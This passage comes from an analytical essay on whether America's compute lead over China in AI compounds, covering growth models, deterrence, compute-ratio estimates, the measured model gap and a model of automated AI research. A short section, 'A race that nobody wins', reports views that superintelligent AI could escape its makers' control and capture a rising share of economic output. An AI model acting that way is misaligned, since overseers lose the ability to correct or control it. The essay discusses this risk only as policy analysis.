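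The figure of 64 to 1 therefore applies only if the leader makes most of its progress in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leading and a following country mathematically, says that the time the follower needs to catch up depends on how quickly the leader's methods spread, while the leader's speed keeps it ahead. A fast leader can reach every milestone first even if each of its methods gets out soon afterwards. But its lead will then be short, and a short lead is worth a lot only when growth is extremely fast.

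### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He considers four objections.

The first is trade. Countries that trade with each other grow more like one economy, so the largest bloc pulls away. America produces about a quarter of world output. If the other three quarters formed a bloc and had the same AI, it would grow three times as fast as America under the formula. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output at the start. Davidson thinks America might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give America about 70 per cent. America's share can't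 rise eightfold from a quarter, but if its output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73 per cent. America and its allies together already have more than half.

A second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. If America stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. It might also use its position to negotiate a deal that kept trade going.

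He expects the loss to be short-lived because growth would already be very fast. The formula supports this, though timing matters. In the example, output approaches infinity in year 100. If the leader loses two thirds of its output in year 0, that date is delayed by 200 years, while the same loss in year 99 delays it by only two. A country that planned to cut itself off would do better to wait until growth was already fast, but by then its technology might have spread.

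Davidson finds the objection about diffusion the most convincing. Japan and China grew faster than America for decades because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. To prevent other countries from catching up the same way in AI, the leader would have to keep its discoveries secret, and its companies would resist because they could earn more by selling abroad. The government would have to block sales that made the country richer. Excluding other democracies would also conflict with many Americans' values.

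Suppose instead that technology spreads freely, so that each economy's growth rate depends on the combined output of both. The economies of 60 and 40 then both start out growing at 1.7 per cent a year and speed up together. Growth is still superexponential, but the split stays at 60 to 40. Superexponential growth therefore makes a lead compound only if the bigger economy keeps the benefits of its size to itself. Secrecy would also slow the leader's own growth, which would start at only 1 per cent a year.

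The fourth objection is that one bloc's breakaway would set a precedent for others. If 100 people each controlled an equal part of the world economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

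Davidson tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI, whether America or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A group that had seized power in a coup might make that effort. He thinks the most likely route is for America and its allies to extend current chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

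Such an extension would go far beyond today's rules, which cover chips, chipmaking tools and some rented computing power. American companies still sell access to their AI models around the world. Under Davidson's conditions, a bloc would also have to keep its AI services, and probably its robots, away from the countries it wanted to outgrow. His argument gives some support to people who expect a lead to compound, but under a much stricter policy than any government has adopted.

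He also left out military action. In the example, the follower still produces a third of the total in year 50. A government that expected its share to fall to 2 per cent might decide to fight while it still had a chance of winning.

### Secrets, factories and the speed of copying

Kokotajlo replied that Davidson had overestimated diffusion, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If a follower takes six months to copy a new product while the leader progresses 100 times as fast as normal, the copy will be behind by 50 years' worth of normal progress. Secrets would also become easier to keep. Once AIs in a data centre did all the research, no human employee would know enough to leak it, and a human spy would have no job to take. Kokotajlo believed that a lead of years would let even a small country outgrow the rest of the world, and that a lead of months might be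 enough, unless other countries attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that followers learn much more from products and public announcements. He also expected copying to speed up along with inventing, since the copiers would have AI too. His main argument was that AI supplies mental work, which is most valuable in combination with factories, raw materials and physical labor, and most of those are outside America. American AI companies would compete to work with them. Their systems might tell German workers how to convert their factories to make robots, and the German government could tax the robots because they would be in Germany. Companies with rare skills would also have bargaining power. ASML could refuse the leader's terms, wait six months and make a deal with whoever was second.

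Kokotajlo answered that European colonisers had also built factories, mines and railways on other people's land without making the local population powerful. He said German engineers without comparable AI would still copy at human speed, and AI that was six months behind would be hopelessly uncompetitive.

By the end, the two disagreed less. Davidson accepted that during a very rapid burst of AI research, six months might equal a millionfold difference in effective compute, which would probably make reverse engineering too slow. But he expected the improvements to run out eventually. Other countries would then obtain equally good AI, and would have time to catch up if factories took years to multiply. Kokotajlo granted this, but expected the factories to multiply within months.

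So they disagree mainly about how quickly robots and factories can reproduce. Suppose a country has a quarter of the world's physical capital and a six-month monopoly on the best AI, while everyone else's capital stays constant. To own half of the total, it has to triple its capital. That takes just under five months if its capital doubles every three months, but 19 months if it doubles every year, and by then the monopoly is long over. In his essay, Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after human-level AI, though he later thought faster growth more plausible. Nobody has evidence on this, because no economy has ever built its own workers. Both men also assume that automated research speeds up progress enormously.

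### Later building could dwarf today's chips

If the world's stock of AI chips grows fourfold a year, today's chips will make up about 0.1 per cent of the stock in five years. A country that is far behind now might therefore catch up by building enough later. If one side has 16 units of compute and the other has 1, and each then adds 1,000, the ratio falls from 16:1 to almost 1:1.

Dan Wang, a China analyst quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless America builds more power stations and revives its manufacturing. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) argues that human thinking limits growth today, but that physical capital becomes the bottleneck once AI can replace it. That would favour China, which is strong in physical capital. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that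 China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's installations of industrial robots and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. Davidson thinks China could produce more than half of world output if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a massive industrial expansion.

This argument assumes that what a country builds later doesn't depend on the chips it has now. In the superexponential example, it depends only on the starting position. But if better AI helps a country design factories and robots, the country with more chips now might also build faster later. A participant in the discussion of *China won't win the AI race* makes this reply, suggesting that America already has the wealth to industrialise quickly, would find the political will, and could get the missing know-how from its AI.

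A calculation by Davidson helps to judge between them. He asks whether a single company with $1 trillion of physical capital could outgrow the world, which has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in nine months. If it doubled every year, it would have only $1.7 trillion by then. With very fast doubling, the size of anyone's present stock hardly matters, but a lead of a few months matters enormously. With slow doubling, China's existing factories matter a lot, and it would have time to obtain good AI. Either way, the number of chips a country owns today would soon be trivial, but the head start those chips had provided would be trivial only if doubling were slow.

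### Enough to deter

A country can deter an attack without the best weapons if it has enough to make the attacker's losses unacceptable. Graylin, who spent 35 years in the technology business in China and America, argues that even if America reached superintelligence first, its advantage could disappear within weeks or months. In his view, America could exploit it in time only by launching an all-out attack on China with an untested system, and China's response would be devastating. He points out that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. The Lowy Institute says that being first clearly mattered in the Second World War, but it is less clear that coming second mattered in the Cold War.

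The argument assumes that both sides can stop worrying about who has more military power once they reach a certain level. In Fogelson and colleagues' terms, deterrence would be an ability with a ceiling, so restricting a rival's compute could only delay when the rival became secure.

Leopold Aschenbrenner disagrees. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". If he is right, the ability to retaliate may not have a ceiling, because it depends on what the other side can find and shoot down. In a hypothetical case, a country has 500 warheads, of which 10 per cent would survive a first strike and reach their targets. Those 50 would be enough to deter a rival. But if the rival's AI became so good at tracking launchers and intercepting missiles that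 only 0.1 per cent got through, an average of 0.5 warheads would reach their targets.

It is unknown whether AI can do that. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether human-level AI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more people's hands. If it mainly spreads destructive power, a lead over China would protect America less than Americans might hope, because the new dangers would come from groups that don't fear retaliation. Graylin makes this point about hackers and terrorists and sees it as a reason for the two governments to cooperate.

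The deterrence argument is fairly strong against the idea that a lead of a few months would let America dictate terms to a nuclear power. It is a weaker reason to dismiss long leads, because submarines and missiles take years to replace, and a country whose deterrent had stopped working might not be able to repair it in time.

### A race that nobody wins

Some people expect the first superintelligent systems to escape everyone's control, in which case it would not matter which country built them. Scott Alexander sets out this view in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten). He considers the scenario in which being first would matter most, where an AI improves itself so quickly that China goes from a six-month lead to having fusion power and starships overnight. Developers normally fix a system's faults at one level of ability before moving on to the next, but in this scenario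 they would skip a million levels. Alexander doubts that such an AI would still do what its makers wanted, and says everyone he knows who believes in this scenario expects it to end in disaster.

Kokotajlo said in the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Nobody can yet choose what those minds would value, because researchers don't know how to instil values reliably. *Redistributive Policies* describes a possible economic result, in which growth accelerates but the AI itself captures a rising share of the output, while the human economy more or less stagnates.

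This argument makes a lead worthless only if the leader is no more likely than the follower to keep control of its AI. Aschenbrenner rejects that assumption. *The Leopold Model*, a critical analysis of his views, says he and his critic agree that everyone loses by default if developers push ahead without solving the problem of control. He thinks a comfortable American lead would make that outcome less likely, because the leader could pause to work on safety. His critic thinks the plan is far too risky.

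Aschenbrenner's reply shifts the question to how the leader would use its time. A lead protects against losing control only if the leader uses some of it for safety. Stopping also gets harder as growth speeds up, because the leader would lose its advantage fastest when it most needed to be careful. If output doubles every month, each month that the leader pauses while its rival continues halves the ratio of its output to the rival's.

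### Enough for everyone

Alexander also considers the case in which AI causes explosive growth and people stay in control. Even then, he has trouble worrying about who wins, because he expects so much wealth that dividing it would stop feeling urgent. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uighurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and that a ruler who controlled such a technology would have no reason for camps because nobody could revolt. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all be decent enough to let people enjoy the results, and that the choice between them does not justify taking a greater risk with human survival.

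The two-economy example partly supports him. By year 99 the follower's share has fallen from 40 to 2 per cent, but its output has nearly tripled, so its people have done well if they care about their standard of living. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that rapid growth might promote peace by easing tensions and encouraging countries to liberalise.

But the follower also has only a fiftieth of the leader's output, and it keeps its wealth only for as long as the leader allows. Alexander assumes that whoever wins is not a sadist, and admits that this condition is "doing a lot of work". The condition is not enough, because a government that neither fears a revolt nor enjoys cruelty might still oppress people for the sake of religion, nationalism or an idea of the good society. Some things would also remain scarce. The same article on the risks of a race cites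 work by Jens Jørund Tyssedal, who argues that AI cannot end scarcity.

Space is the largest resource that countries could still fight over. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Davidson thinks this could make a temporary lead permanent. If America reached 90 per cent of world output because its technology was far ahead, other countries would eventually catch up as technology approached its limits. But if America had claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others would hold only the remaining tenth. He is unsure whether a country with 60 per cent of output could seize more than 60 per cent of the resources, since the others would have good reason to resist. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races for such resources among the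 hard-to-reverse decisions that could arrive within a few years of each other.

Alexander expects there to be enough star systems for everyone and thinks people would compete for the nearest ones mainly for status. He may be right about the very long run. But governments deciding about chips now can take little comfort from this, because they would have to trust a victorious rival's goodwill.

### AI as an ordinary technology

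Others expect no explosion. Alexander argues that the races for electricity, the car and the computer hardly changed the balance of power between countries. Thomas Edison and Henry Ford became rich, but every developed country now has all three inventions. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, whereas a country two years behind in AI has slightly worse AI. Alexander accuses many people of inconsistency because they call AI an ordinary technology when asked to worry about safety, and a race that America must win when asked to slow down.

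If AI is an ordinary technology, a country benefits from it by putting it to use. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests between America and China, including inventing the best model, adopting AI in the economy and adopting it in national security organisations. Graylin believes America is concentrating on the wrong contest. The US military can take more than a year to certify a model, and he cites reports that it planned recent operations against Iran with a 20-month-old version of Claude. Meanwhile, ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also expects China to be strongest in applications, because China already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure.

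An army that uses 20-month-old models gets no direct benefit from a six-month lead at the frontier. But chips may matter just as much, because a country that wants AI in every factory and office needs far more of them than one that wants a single excellent model. American companies are also spending much more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. If adoption decides the outcome, a compute lead could bring the broad economic advantage that RAND expects even if the lead never compounds.

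Views about the speed of AI progress lead directly to different export policies. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that much depends on whether progress accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. If it accelerates, they want controls on the whole chip supply chain, as tight as the government can enforce. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) applied the same test but judged that progress had reached a plateau, so strict controls would cost American companies the world's biggest chip market for little benefit. Two months later Anthropic gave its partners Claude Mythos Preview, and by the autumn Amodei was describing progress as drastically faster than before. The plateau is no longer an accurate description of the models, but the commentary's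 reasoning could still be sound for someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy however good the models get.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries that give up safety rules to gain a lead in AI accept "permanent risks for temporary benefits". Many politicians and companies claim that America should put off regulating AI until it has beaten China. Abiri points out that this makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. He rejects all three claims. Against the first, he cites a popular chatbot ranking in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

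Those figures are nearly two years old, and the gap in scores can shrink without the gap in time shrinking. Abiri's reasoning holds up better than his data. Rules that a government has dismantled are hard to rebuild, and a leaked model can't be recalled, so the harm from haste can easily outlast a lead of a few months. But he also concedes that the bargain might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive benefits. A year's lead amounts to about 2 per cent growth in an economy that doubles every 30 years, but a 4,096-fold increase in one that doubles every month. So even leads in AI that last only months could be important, unless growth stays slow.

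## How many months the compute lead has bought so far

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that American AI labs have roughly 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, but that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about six and a half months. IFP calculated that a 16-to-1 advantage should put Chinese labs about 13 months behind, and that they make up half of that by distilling American models.

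According to ChinaTalk, IFP compared the compute that leading labs in each country can use, including chips that Chinese labs rent abroad, and converted the ratio into months using the past relationship between compute and ability. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that IFP drew this relationship from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many tests. IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model to estimate what distillation is worth, and arrived at about six and a half months.

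The non-profit 80,000 Hours describes the same estimate as equivalent to giving Chinese labs four times as many chips. That would reduce the ratio from 16:1 to 4:1. The time lead would halve, because it is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio, and log 4 is half of log 16.

The evidence on distillation is thin. In one DeepSeek experiment, a small model trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But the small model started out weak, and DeepSeek was training it on a model it owned. A Chinese flagship model is already strong, so it has less to learn, and American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning. IFP's estimate also attributes the whole difference between 13 months and the observed gap to distillation, and none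 of it to published papers, hiring or theft.

Others estimate a somewhat smaller benefit from distillation. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without it. The estimate from inside DeepSeek, that the gap would grow to nine months, also implies a benefit of three to six months.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Let R be the ratio of the two sides' compute and g the yearly growth factor of effective compute. The time lead in years is then:

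t = ln R ÷ ln g

In Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful each year. Effective compute therefore grows 14-fold a year. At that rate, a 16-to-1 lead is worth ln(16) ÷ ln(14) = 1.05 years, or 12.6 months, which is very close to IFP's figure of 13 months.

Those growth rates come from older data. Some of Epoch AI's newer work would lengthen the estimate, and some would shorten it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same pace in a dataset of 500 machines, whose performance doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, if developers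 use more chips for longer on each model, but not indefinitely. If its growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving at the old rate, effective compute would grow sevenfold a year and the same 16-to-1 lead would be worth about 17 months.

However, Epoch AI found that progress on its index of AI ability sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. If all of this speed-up came from faster growth in effective compute, ln g would rise by 90 per cent too, and effective compute would grow about 150-fold a year. A 16-to-1 compute lead would then be worth only 6.6 months, which is almost exactly the observed gap, without assuming any distillation.

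This shows how much the 13 months depends on the growth rate, but it does not refute IFP, because the calculation assumes that Chinese labs get every new method as soon as American labs do. DeepSeek actually took four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model, even with American models to learn from. A range of 7 to 17 months is a fairer estimate of the lead that a 16 to 1 compute advantage should give.

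Because the formula assumes shared methods, "13 months without distillation" describes Chinese labs that can no longer train on American models' answers but still keep up with American methods in every other way. ChinaTalk uses a similar figure, 13 to 14 months, for a China that lost every benefit of following closely behind America. It calls these benefits "drafting", after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. For instance, a lab that waits a few months can buy the same training data and practice environments for perhaps a tenth of the price. By the formula, a China that lost all of these benefits would be more than 13 months behind, because its methods would fall behind as well.

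### Sixteen times as much of what?

Estimates of the American compute lead range from 3.5:1 to 50:1. Most are compatible because they count different things. The last column shows how many months of lead each ratio would equal if effective compute grew 14-fold a year.

| Lead | What it compares | Months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | A leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart | 5.7 |
| 5 to 1 | Each country's share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 | 7.3 |
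| 7 to 1 | AI compute delivered to each country since 2022 | 8.8 |
| 11 to 1 | The two countries' compute if America tightened its controls | 10.9 |
| 16 to 1 | Compute available to the top labs in each country | 12.6 |
| 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 17.8 |

Accounts of the IFP study disagree about what the figure of 16 refers to. 80,000 Hours applies it to each country's total AI compute. ServerNews, a Russian technology site summarising a South China Morning Post report, applies it to compute for training, and ChinaTalk applies it to the compute that top labs can use.

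The 16-fold figure can hardly refer to national totals. ServerNews reports that IFP estimates China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and 16 times that is 74 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published while China's first H200 orders were still pending, cites an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million for the whole world. Even if the world's stock grew 2.5-fold in the following year, it would reach only 50 million.

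The national lead of the United States over China is more like five or seven to one. The AI Futures Project got five from a US share of 75 per cent and a Chinese share of 15 per cent. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Dan Wang also uses seven to one in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*.

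Rented chips probably explain much of the difference. A chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian if analysts go by location and as Chinese if they go by user. IFP believes nearly a quarter of China's compute is rented abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If the 10 per cent figure excludes those chips, Chinese companies use about 13 per cent of the world's compute, and the American lead falls to 5.4 to 1.

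Some sources also give China an eighth of the world's compute. The figure comes from ChinaTalk, which added up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rentals and reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's second estimate, based on how much compute China's models need for training and serving users, was nearly the same. The world as a whole has eight times as much compute as China, but America's lead is smaller. If America had 72 per cent of the world's compute, it would have just under six times as much as China.

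The two ChinaTalk estimates agree, which is reassuring, but neither is precise. The supply count has a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If American compute is held fixed and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the time lead differs by four and a half months between the two ends of that range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the total, which implies a total of about two million through 2025. It appears to leave out rented chips, which would explain why its total is lower than ChinaTalk's. IFP's 4.6 million is higher partly because it is more recent.

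Of the two remaining national figures, the 11 to 1 is a forecast of what tighter controls would achieve. The 50 to 1, from 80,000 Hours, compares what the two countries make, not what they already have, so it is a guide to what would happen if China had to rely on its own factories. The ratio for new supply is smaller when measured by spending. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that big American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their Chinese counterparts $102 billion, or 7.5 to 1, though compute costs more in China.

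### How much one project has

A country's chips help its best model only if the lab training that model can use them. The AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, not all of which it used for AI, and that OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent. DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent. America had only five times as much compute as China, but Google had about 15 times as much as DeepSeek, and as much as all of China.

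In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China gathers two thirds of its chips into one project. That would cut America's compute advantage over the best Chinese project from 15-fold to between 1.5-fold and 2-fold. At 14-fold annual growth, the lead would shrink from about a year to two or three months, without China obtaining any more chips. The group chose these assumptions to favour China, which quickly centralises nearly all of its compute in the scenario while America hardly centralises at all.

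Other figures from 2025 and 2026 suggest that individual Chinese labs are still small. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By one estimate in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

Parrack's estimate of 3.5 to 1 between labs is much lower than IFP's 16 to 1. At 3.5 to 1, the lead predicted from compute alone is 5.7 months, which is about the actual lead and leaves little for distillation to explain. IFP's finding that distillation closes half the gap therefore depends on its higher ratio. The estimates may differ partly because of the choice of Chinese lab, since ByteDance and Alibaba have far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot. IFP's ratio seems more relevant to the record so far, because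 small companies like Moonshot have built many of China's best models.

Comparing the right pair of labs may still give the wrong ratio, because labs also use their chips to serve customers. American labs have many more customers. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Suppose the 16 to 1 ratio covers all of the labs' chips, and American labs use half of theirs to serve customers while Chinese labs use a quarter. The lead in chips for research and training would then be less than 11 to 1, and the predicted gap would fall by nearly two months.

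American labs have also shifted from pre-training to post-training, which now takes most of their compute. Pre-training took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and is projected to take 7 per cent by late 2026, while post-training's share is projected to rise from about 5 per cent to 55. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* takes these estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Distillation saves a follower the most in post-training, so a given compute ratio may give a shorter lead than it did when pre-training dominated.

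### The record since 2023

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Each of these gaps is the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score on 31 March, eight months earlier. But the scores are uncertain, and DeepSeek-V3.2's range runs from about 141 to about 147. The gap would be nearly a year at the bottom of that range, measured from the release of OpenAI's o1, and seven and a half months at the top, measured from the release of OpenAI's o3.

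The measured gap also depends on when labs release their models. If a Chinese lab releases a model as good as the American frontier of four months earlier, then releases nothing for six months, its best model will be ten months behind, although the lab may have made steady progress in the meantime. Lin reports that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. The largest measured gaps would then grow even if the smallest ones did not.

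Public release dates also understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese labs rush theirs out. Anthropic, for example, held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release for several months. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months for this difference, which would make the real lead around nine months.

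Measurements from late 2026 make the lead look large in points but small in months. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses the same firm's scores to put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind the best public closed models.

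Both can be right if the American frontier has just jumped. American models were at Kimi's level three months ago and may have gained many points since. The three-month figure doesn't measure how long Moonshot will need to reach 65. Epoch AI's own data contain a milder mismatch between months and points. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind closed ones. But it also found that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months.

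The gap also differs between skills. Epoch AI put Z.AI's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5 in cybersecurity, about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

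The smallest gap in circulation is a percentage rather than a number of months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web (2026). Heffernan traces this to a ranking in which people choose between two models' answers, where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The percentage is arbitrary because such scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to both would cut it to 1.6 per cent without changing anything about the models. The 39-point difference is more informative. On the usual scale for such rankings, it means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so this test is a poor guide to which would be better at hard research.

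### Has the lead lengthened?

A lead that compounds should grow when measured in months, because a constant ratio of computing power and a constant growth rate give a constant time lead.

The lead has not clearly grown. Most recent estimates fall between three and nine months, on either side of the seven-month average since 2023. Uncertain scores and irregular releases could easily hide a trend of a month or two a year. Such a trend would also require a large change in the ratio of American to Chinese compute. IFP projected that China's compute would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, slightly less than double. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year over the same period, the ratio rises by a third to a half, but the time lead rises by only one or two months.

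A steady gap in months is more favourable to America than it looks, because progress has sped up. When the whole field moves faster, a constant ratio of compute should be worth fewer months. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the frontier advanced by about seven index points a year before April 2024, so a follower seven months behind was about four points behind. At the later rate of 14 points a year, seven months is about eight points. The frontier has recently moved even faster, from 154 points for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 a year later. If the typical gap has been about seven months throughout, the difference in ability between American and Chinese models has at least doubled.

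This is some evidence that the lead is widening, but not specifically that it is compounding. American companies have been spending far more than Chinese ones, and export controls have limited what Chinese companies can buy. Either could have widened the lead without any compounding.

The next year's figures will be even harder to interpret. Nearly all the models in this record came out before the November 2026 rule on overseas chip rentals, and before American companies' new defences against distillation had much time to take effect. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese AI capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments and spying. Washington and the American labs are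 now trying to cut off the second part. If IFP is right about distillation, stopping it completely would lengthen the gap from six and a half months to 13. That would be a large and valuable gain for America, but it would come from ending copying, and the gap would then stop growing unless something else was widening it.

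## Whether AI-driven research makes a lead grow

A compute lead is most likely to compound through automated AI research, because a leader with more chips might improve its methods faster than its rival. Economists have worked out when this would happen, and in November 2026 outside investigators published measurements from inside a leading American lab.

### The feedback loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe AI research with an equation:

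yearly improvement in methods = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ

A is the efficiency of a lab's methods, so if A doubles, each chip achieves twice as much. Research effort combines labour, whether human or AI, with compute for experiments. φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and constant effort yields ever smaller percentage gains. λ allows for crowding, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as many discoveries. θ scales the overall rate of progress.

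Once AI can do the research labour, better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find better methods. This loop speeds up progress only if doubling research effort eventually more than doubles the efficiency of the methods. Suppose a lab doubles its effort and its methods eventually become 2.4 times as efficient. Its chips can now run 2.4 times as many AI researchers, so the next round starts with a bigger increase than the last, and progress speeds up although the lab has bought no chips and hired nobody. If the methods become only 1.7 times as efficient, each round adds less than the one before, and growth slows.

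Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues call the faster case "self-sustaining acceleration" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In these models, a machine that can design better machines doesn't necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" set one off.

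The loop can also fail for lack of chips. More AI researchers add to research effort only if thinking can partly replace experiments, for example by making them smaller or better chosen. Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. If thinking and experiments are complements, a lab with a million brilliant AI researchers but few spare chips will have many ideas it can't test.

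### Two labs with a 10-to-1 compute lead

In a simple example, the leading lab has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1, and neither buys more. They start with equally good methods, AIs do all the research, and neither lab learns from the other. With φ at 0.2 and λ at 1, doubling research effort eventually makes methods 2.4 times as efficient. At first, the leader's methods improve at a rate of 100 per cent a year and the follower's at 10 per cent.

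At one extreme, thinking can replace experiments entirely, so research effort depends on the number of AI researchers, which grows with efficiency. At the other, effort depends only on the compute available for experiments. With C for a lab's compute and t for years, the equation gives:

- substitutes: A = (1 − 0.02 × C × t)^(−5)
- complements: A = (1 + 0.08 × C × t)^1.25

| Year | Leader, substitutes | Follower, substitutes | Ratio | Leader, complements | Follower, complements | Ratio |
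|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.11 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.10 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 1.23 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 1.20 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 98 | 1.36 | 72 | 4.6 | 1.31 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 1.52 | 2,060 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 4.2 |

With substitutes, the leader's efficiency approaches infinity in year 5, so some limit must take effect before then. With complements, the leader still pulls ahead, but its advantage in methods cannot exceed about 18 to 1.

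In both cases the follower moves along the same curve as the leader at a tenth of the speed. It needs ten years to do what the leader did in one, so the time lead grows by nine years every year, whether or not progress accelerates. The lead would also grow if the loop were too weak to sustain itself. If thinking replaced experiments but doubling research effort made methods only 1.7 times as efficient, the leader's growth rate would halve over four years, but its methods would by then be 11 times as efficient as the follower's.

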